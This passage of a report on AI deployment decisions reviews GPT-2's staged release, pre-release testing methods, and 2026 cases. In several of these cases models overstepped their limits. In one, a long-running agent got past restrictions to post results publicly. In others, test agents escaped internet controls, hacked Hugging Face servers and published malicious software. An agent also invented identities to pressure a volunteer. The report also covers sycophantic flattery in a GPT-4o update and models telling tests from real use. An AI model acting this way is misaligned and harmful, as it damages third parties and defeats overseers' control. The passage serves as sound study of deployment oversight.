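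Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and warned that gradual rollouts can expose people to harmful behaviour before a developer has dealt with it. This objection is strongest where the developer could have learned the same thing from a few hundred informed volunteers, and weaker for effects that appear only when millions of people use a model.

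### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more. About half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. The model also made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

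Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the academic reaction to OpenAI withholding GPT-2 as largely negative. Critics argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recorded complaints that secrecy made the work harder to verify, but found that people in AI policy mostly responded positively. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought its release strategy "could have been much better". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision. It argued against the comparison with Photoshop, saying that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

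The four versions of GPT-2 differed in their number of parameters, or weights.

| Step in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI shared | Reasons for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions; the two largest versions, for partners only | Lower risk of misuse than the full model; many groups could already train something similar |
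| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models | Beneficial uses; little sign of misuse; research with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | Only slightly more convincing than the August version; no strong evidence of misuse |

Four research institutions studied the model under agreements that took extensive negotiation. Cornell tested whether people believed the text it generated, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect the text after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model.

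Some of the partners' findings were worrying. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had chosen the better of GPT-2's samples. Middlebury's researchers trained copies of the model on four extremist ideologies and got consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector was right about 95% of the time, but the company had written in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. A website that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would label 50,000 out of every million as fake.

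Two findings supported releasing the largest version of GPT-2. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the largest was barely more convincing than the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI had also found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had begun to build tools for this. Meanwhile, users had used the smaller versions to complete code, correct grammar, write poetry and play games.

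By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters that month, described in *OpenGPT-2*, so that others could build on it. Anyone could therefore download a model of that size more than two months before OpenAI's final release. OpenAI still finished its staged release, partly to give later developers a complete example.

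Reactions softened somewhat as the process went on. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own text generator, Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

In its 2025 post, OpenAI treated GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" left over from the time when it expected a sudden jump in AI. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had helped plan the release, answered that nobody had based the decision on such a jump. The company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which Brundage considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. Nolan reported that Brundage feared OpenAI was now requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would stop releasing models.

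Brundage's account of the history is better supported, because OpenAI's statements from 2019 discuss spam, propaganda and replication, not a sudden leap. The absence of misuse over nine months does not show that the caution was unnecessary, since low risk and a well-chosen delay would each have produced that result. The case is weaker evidence that staging works. OpenAI had said that a partner's finding or malicious use could change its plans, but it had not said how bad a finding would have to be, and it released the full model even after Middlebury's result. Each step also put weights on the internet permanently, so OpenAI could have cancelled later releases but could not have withdrawn earlier ones.

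### Methods of anticipation

A developer that plans to learn from use should still try to foresee problems, because even a small first release exposes someone to risk. A company that has built an agent to read and answer a customer's email, for example, can try to do this in several ways.

The simplest way to foresee problems is to write scenarios. Staff choose a user, a setting and a goal, then describe what happens step by step. For example, a landlord lets an AI agent answer tenants, and it promises a repair that nobody schedules. The staff then change one detail at a time. The tenant might write poor English or be dishonest, or ten thousand landlords might use the agent in the same cold week. For each version, staff note who suffers, what the first sign of trouble would be, and what would have prevented it. Scenarios don't show how likely the events are, and they include only what their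 writers can imagine.

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford examined how well AI researchers foresee harm from their work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking that year for a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harmful uses. They read 35 papers posted before the conference. Some of the statements treated harm as something that happens only in war or a mass disaster, or counted benefits to companies as benefits to everyone. Others left responsibility to the engineers who would later apply the work, or treated theoretical research as exempt. One said that its method might confuse engineers if it failed, but that it "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

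Other statements did better by considering several groups of people, giving concrete examples of failure or admitting uncertainty. Boyarskaya and her colleagues recommend starting from the people a system could affect, including those who never use it, such as a lecturer whom students rate on a website. They warn that general checklists can narrow the imagination. They also describe how developers built software to judge the mood of product reviews and others later used such software to predict suicidal intent, a use that a checklist for the original product might well have missed.

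The study is small and does not count how often each fault appeared. Its subjects were researchers meeting a new conference requirement, not executives deciding on a release. But it shows the kinds of mistakes that capable specialists make when they think about harm on their own, which is a reason to bring in outsiders at the scenario stage.

Threat modelling starts with an attacker. Staff identify who might want to misuse the model, what each of them wants, what skills and money they have, and what steps they would have to take to cause harm. Staff then ask which steps the model makes easier and where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence. For the email agent, a thief might begin by sending the landlord a message with hidden instructions to change the bank details for rent.

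For GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues divided attackers into unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. OpenAI monitored online forums for the first two groups. It found that people discussing misuse had little technical understanding, and such discussion had declined by mid-May, which suggested that press coverage had prompted much of it. OpenAI could not observe the well-funded groups, though it thought they were the most likely to have the means and motive. A threat model can be least informative about the most dangerous attackers. It can also miss harm that no attacker intends, such as damage an AI agent causes while doing an ordinary task.

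Before a model is finished, staff can forecast its capabilities by measuring several smaller or earlier models and extending the trend to the new one. They then prepare safeguards for the level they expect. The credibility scores for GPT-2 show how a short trend can mislead. Extending the trend between the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters would have predicted a score of about 7.3 for the largest version, which scored 6.91. That forecast would have been too high, and therefore cautious, but others can be too low, especially when users add better tools or further training. A forecast also covers only the abilities that somebody chose to measure.

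In red teaming, people try to make the model cause harm. They agree on what would count as a failure, build a realistic setting, try many kinds of attack and record what works. The developer then repairs the weaknesses and has them try again. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but if every attack fails, the developer learns only that these testers did not find a way with the tools and time they had. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

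A small trial replaces invented situations with real ones. The developer gives the model to a few people, monitors it closely, decides beforehand what would end the trial, and keeps the ability to end it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good recent example, in which staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one case, its user told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it got past its restrictions and posted them on a public website.

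OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the actions they missed were of low severity. The company then restored limited access.

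This is strong support for trials, though OpenAI was reporting on itself and did not say how many sessions it had observed. Even in this case, it could not undo everything, because other people had copied the method in the public post before it was quickly withdrawn, though without causing harm. Company staff are also unusual users, and a trial lasting a few weeks cannot reveal a harm that builds up over years or affects one user in a million.

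### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a model causes a certain serious harm once in every million conversations, and that its developer tests it in 10,000 conversations before release. If each conversation carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of seeing the harm at least once in *n* conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

The developer has about a 1% chance of finding the problem. If the public then holds ten million conversations a day with the model, the developer should expect ten cases a day.

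The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the developer has seen no cases in 10,000 tests and wants to know how high the true rate could be. At the usual 95% confidence level, the answer is the rate at which 10,000 clean conversations in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

The clean result shows only that the rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, a rate at that limit would still mean 3,000 cases a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm at least once, the developer would need about three million test conversations and a reliable way to recognise the harm.

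Anticipating where a harm will occur can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find it. Suppose a harm occurs only when a user is in a particular kind of crisis, that such conversations make up one in 10,000, and that the harm occurs in one in a hundred of them. About 300 well-made tests of such conversations would then give a 95% chance of finding it. Somebody first has to think of testing that group, so the methods in the previous section and the statistics depend on each other. The developer also needs to know how common such conversations are to estimate the number of cases a day from the result.

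Both calculations assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. Testing a model on a million polite questions written by staff would reveal little about how it responds to an angry teenager, or how it behaves when given a difficult task and internet access.

### When tests harmed outsiders

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 of models attacking real outside systems during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another as they looked for answers elsewhere. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks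 before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which also noted that Meta had reported break-ins by its models during testing.

OpenAI had received a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that observation was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI later called the break-in a "warning shot". The monitored trial of the long-running model had shown how much a company can learn from close observation, but it covered work by staff, while the break-in came from tests with fewer safeguards.

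The disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models in six of 141,006 test runs had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one run Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers before the website hosting it took it down. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

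Anthropic's understanding of these events changed within two months. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything was a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It also found a fourth break-in, from January, in records it had missed in its first search. It found no others as serious in a wider search of about 481 million records.

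Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed signs of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, although always after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

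AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It had judged the risk of doing so acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

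Anthropic's figure is about one run in 23,500 and AISI's is about one in 12. The two organisations counted different things, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the gap shows how much a result depends on the task, tools and access that testers provide. In all these tests, the testers told models to attack something, usually with safeguards off, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

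The incidents support one part of the case for learning from use, because real conditions exposed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a trial, and releasing the model to the public in stages later could not have protected it. Learning was also slow, since nobody discovered a January break-in until August, when someone searched the right records.

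### Which harms can wait for experience

Learning from use works best for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. For example, if an agent forgets instructions in long sessions, a few hundred users will encounter the fault within days and can see that something has gone wrong. The developer can then retrain the model or restore the old one, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. Delaying the model for months to predict every such fault would do its users more harm than most of the faults would.

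Some harms are common but hard to see. If a model ranks job applicants unfairly, each applicant sees only a rejection, and the employer may be satisfied with the people it hires. The developer can learn of this from use only if someone collects the decisions and compares them across groups. Gradual harms, such as people losing a skill they have handed over to a model, raise Collingridge's dilemma again, because many people may depend on the product by the time anyone can measure the harm.

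Rare harms also have to be judged by their severity. If one conversation in a million ends with a wrongly cancelled hotel booking, a developer can release the model, compensate the customers and use their complaints to find the cause. If one in a million helps somebody make a dangerous pathogen, a small trial will almost certainly miss it, the person responsible will hide it, and no later version can undo the result. Downloadable weights make this worse because the developer cannot recall them. For harms like these, a developer has to test for the capability before release and restrict access unless it can rule the capability out.

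## Whether deliberation changes what is released

Responsiveness is easy to promise, so outsiders need a way to check for it. They can look for four signs that deliberation made a difference:

- somebody recorded a concern before the decision;
- somebody who knew of it had the power to delay the release;
- the release changed as a result, in its timing, audience or safeguards, or in the model itself;
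- the decision-makers put their reason on record.

Evidence that deliberation changed a release has to include a concern recorded before the decision, because people remember their doubts differently once they know the outcome. It also has to include the reason for the change, because a company short of computing power might postpone a launch and later describe the delay as caution.

A developer can deliberate honestly and still fail this test, because a release should go ahead unchanged if staff raise a concern and the people in charge investigate it and find it mistaken. The test is therefore more informative when applied to a series of releases than to a single one. If staff raised concerns about twenty models and the developer never changed any of them, it would need to explain why.

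### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April OpenAI began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through review. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of users on the old version, and they liked it. Some of the internal experts who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

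The company then had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because the users in the trial had reacted well, and it later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in the *New York Times*, and reported a more specific warning about the update, which staff called HH. HH had done best in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

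OpenAI says that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. The difference matters because the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so overruling an explicit warning about it would have been harder to defend than overruling a vague unease.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was also among those Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI had admitted the fault, but it did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

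OpenAI also changed its review process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, considered an early trial for volunteers, and said it would explain the known limitations of both small and large updates. In October 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model sometimes misled users, which was what its promise about behavioural problems required. The promise may not have caused the decision, since the Hugging Face breach had put the company under much more scrutiny by then.

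### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of Mythos Preview's alignment before most of its staff could use the model, which it had not done for any earlier model. Early signs in training had suggested very strong capabilities, and Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later disclosed that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions. It had also discovered oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

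In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, all without human help. The same ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, which tested it for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company used their results in its risk assessment, but its account of the release decision does not mention any outsider taking part in it.

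Anthropic rated the catastrophic risks as low. It expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to remain low even if it released the model to everyone. It restricted the release because wide availability could speed up cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reported that on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies to strengthen their defences.

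About 50 organisations had access to Mythos at first. Anthropic then planned to add roughly 70 more, but the White House objected because of concerns about computing capacity and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company first spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

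The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that the company declined to name them. The expansion was more than twice the size of the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the objection, so readers cannot tell from it whether officials changed their minds, obtained conditions or lost the argument. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, but the collaborators it listed were software specialists and officials.

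Anthropic also said it was not yet releasing such a model to everyone because general release required strong safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Yet by 12 June customers were using Fable 5, which relied on safeguards to block cybersecurity work. The announcement of 2 June does not explain why the wait ended so soon.

### Cases with thinner records

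The American government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had an obvious effect, but it came with no public explanation that outsiders could assess. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter it received on 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, but he did not make clear what had changed in the model.

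In an older dispute at OpenAI, an internal objection may have succeeded for a time. In 2020 the company let Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, use its language model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over the risk in memos and on Slack, and some said adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish how much Krueger's objection contributed to either decision.

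In October 2025 Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI later dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the plan. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". These conflicting accounts are not enough to show whether OpenAI dismissed her because of her objection.

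| Case | Concern recorded beforehand? | Power to delay? | Did the release change? | Reason on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2020–21 | Yes, in memos | Yes | Access ended and the rules changed | Unclear |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, but accounts differ on how specific it was | Yes | Not before launch; OpenAI withdrew it within days | Yes, a week after launch |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, in test findings | Yes | Chosen organisations only | Yes, at launch |
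| Fable 5 suspension, 2026 | Not in the government's letter | Yes | Offline for over two weeks | Only in general terms |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes, in test findings | Yes | OpenAI held the model back | Yes, in outline |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of deliberation changing a release. Its testers could demonstrate working attacks, whereas GPT-4o's testers had only an unfavourable impression that conflicted with good quantitative results. Anthropic admits that its assessments increasingly rest on subjective judgement, because its models now score too high on many of its tests for the results to be informative. Developers will therefore face decisions like the one about GPT-4o more often.

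These cases don't show how often deliberation succeeds, because companies have an incentive to publicise their restraint, while an overruled objection usually becomes public only if the release goes wrong or an employee discloses it. If the GPT-4o update had been slightly less flattering, outsiders might never have heard about the testers' doubts.

### Questioning the aim as well as the work

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, quoted in Reis's *Design Concept* (2026), define reflexivity as rethinking the "moral division of labour" in science and innovation. Under the usual division, an engineer is responsible for making the system work and someone else is responsible for what people do with it. Reflexivity requires the engineer to ask whether this division is good enough.

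In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) distinguish reflection within a professional framework from reflection on the framework itself. They interviewed 14 people in policing, business, research and survivor support who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One interviewee, who worked on investigations, took care to label, audit and validate data. This is reflection within the framework of an investigation, which aims to find exploitation. The same person said that people involved in exploitation "have no right to privacy", so the checks did not cover whether to collect the data at all.

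Another interviewee, who built tools for police and border agencies, questioned the categories themselves. This person pointed out that a system that gives priority only to women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable. Improving the system's accuracy would make this mistake more consistent.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also traced where concerns disappear. Some people did not notice a problem, or noticed it and gave more weight to something else. Others lacked the authority or money to act, or passed responsibility to others. One developer argued that whoever applies a technology must question its ethics, because its creator cannot know how people will use it. Some concerns influenced a design that nobody deployed or maintained. People were better able to act on their doubts when they had time, experience of more than one profession, and a mandate that let them refuse.

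None of the interviewees worked on frontier models, and the researchers heard them describe their work but did not observe it. The study therefore cannot show how common these failures are at OpenAI or Anthropic. Its distinction is still useful there because both companies already reflect a great deal within their frameworks.

After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI asked why its tests had missed the sycophancy and began improving them. It could also have asked why it treated a user's daily return as a sign of success. OpenAI says people return to a product because it is useful. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, but it is a good reason to doubt that daily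 return measures success. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Devices for reflection

Telling people to reflect achieves little if they are busy and their managers want to launch. Reis warns that pressure at work can make reflection socially risky. Several measures reduce that risk by making it part of somebody's job to raise doubts.

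In a pre-mortem, the people responsible for a release imagine that it has already failed and explain why. The chair might begin, "It is six months from now, and we have withdrawn the model." Everyone writes down causes alone for ten minutes, so that the most senior person does not influence the others, and then reads them out. The group chooses the most plausible and most damaging causes and assigns each to someone who must find a test, a safeguard or a good reason to accept the risk. For GPT-4o, someone might have written that users enjoyed the flattery in a short comparison but could not stand it over a weekend of use.

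A pre-mortem usually doesn't question the team's existing aims, because people imagine failing by the measures they already use. The chair can correct this by adding a harder case, in which the launch met every target and the team regrets it anyway.

An assigned opponent makes the best possible case against release. This person needs the raw results, several days to study them, and the right to question the staff who ran the tests. A company should rotate the job so that nobody becomes known for always saying no. Colleagues can treat the opposition as a performance, but it is harder to dismiss when the opponent has real doubts, as a member of the Model Behavior team did in April 2025.

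Written dissent lets any reviewer file a short objection before the decision, stating the problem, the evidence and what would settle the matter. The decision-maker must answer it in writing before launch, and both documents go to the board. This would supply two parts of the test of responsiveness, the recorded concern and the recorded reason. Having to write an objection down also makes it more precise. A tester who had to explain in writing why GPT-4o felt off might have attached ten bad business ideas that the model had praised, and a colleague could have checked them in an afternoon. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend a similar record of which concerns people considered, whose interests they put first, who decided, and which alternatives they rejected.

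Protected reporting is for cases where the objector's managers are part of the problem. It lets staff take a concern to the board or an approved outside body, sets written rules on what they may disclose, and bans retaliation. The ban offers little protection unless someone independent of management judges complaints about retaliation. Staff also have to trust the protection, and their trust will depend mostly on what happens to the first people who use it.

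### Whether staff can dissent

News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach and that Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the breach.

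OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went further than the researchers had admitted. In its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app the company had not approved. A spokeswoman said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

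The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had proposed that developers agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot inspect. He said he had removed company secrets from the proposal and had permission to discuss it with the outside researcher. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the access itself had not been a problem.

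OpenAI had not disclosed the specific violations when the dispute became public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot easily avoid doing the same.

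There is also evidence that OpenAI tolerated a good deal of dissent. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a public post in which Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. However, signing a petition with more than a thousand others is safer than objecting alone to a launch that is a week away.

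In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked the company to keep working with outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may deal with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The three had feared that it would use the dismissals to end its work with outside evaluators, but this has not happened, and in November the company signed agreements with METR and others. Clear rules for employees would do more to repair the damage, because researchers would know before a conversation whether they could be dismissed for it.

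Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September is weaker evidence about dissent inside a company. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He feared that pressure to race would force companies to skip oversight steps. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had less to gain from the company's success but had also seen few of its decisions.

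*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, so a senior employee could evidently agree in public with a severe critic. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. A resignation can make a concern public, but it also removes a sceptic from the next release decision.

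### Competition and ceremony

A pessimist could conclude that competition determines what companies release and that deliberation only produces documents. When Jan Leike left as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. Coxon claimed that executives privately fear the technology but continue because they expect others to be less responsible, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If that is right, better arguments about danger would not change what companies do, because their executives already accept that the technology is dangerous.

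The view fits the launch of the GPT-4o update but does not easily explain Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general sale. Many customers would have paid for the model, and Anthropic's own policy did not require the company to withhold it. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A company that only wanted to appear cautious could have published the same warnings and sold the model anyway.

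The pessimist can reply that the companies gave up little by waiting. Anthropic could wait because it was ahead, and some of the world's largest companies were using its model through Project Glasswing. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra the following month. Both delays were shorter than the time Anthropic expected competitors to need to catch up with Mythos Preview.

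This reply is a good reason to expect less restraint from a developer that has fallen behind, but the changes still had real effects. Defenders found thousands of serious flaws before the public could use a model like Mythos Preview, and users never received a version of Astra that OpenAI considered too misleading. Competition seems to have limited how long the developers would wait and how much they would give up, but they still changed who received a model and when.

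Deliberation had much less effect on whether the developers continued as planned. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with a version for general use, and OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later releases. As Genus and Stirling warned, the discussion was mostly about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's current pause on general releases could become a harder test of deliberation's effect if a competitor launches a stronger model during the pause.

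## What secrecy keeps out of the discussion

Outsiders know about the argument over the GPT-4o update because OpenAI later described it and employees talked to reporters. Nobody outside the company knew of the argument before the launch, so no outsider could have joined it. Developers often have good reasons for keeping such discussions private, but how long those reasons last varies from weeks to decades.

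### Five reasons to withhold information

Developers spend heavily on finding out which data to train a model on and how to clean it, and a rival who could read the results could skip the experiments. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* makes this case and calls the data and methods a model's "secret recipe". The California law it discusses has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The law lists 12 kinds of information but does not define how much detail a summary needs, so each developer has to judge how little it can safely publish. A trade secret has no fixed term, but it loses its value once rivals find the same method or a better one, which in AI may take only months. Trade secrecy is a good reason to hide training data and methods, but it is a poor reason to hide a finding that the model misleads its users, because rivals could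 use that finding to win customers but not to build their own models.

Some details are dangerous to publish only until someone fixes the flaw they describe. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to find weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the attack in general terms that September. Other details, such as instructions for making a pathogen, never become safe to publish, but a developer can usually still disclose that a weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it.

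Governments classify information such as which military systems remain open to attack, or how they learned of a hostile group's plans. Disclosure could get people killed or end a source of intelligence, so the case for secrecy is strong. Classification can last for decades, and neither the developer nor an evaluator can lift it. But a government can publish its testing rules while keeping the results classified, and the White House has not published its framework.

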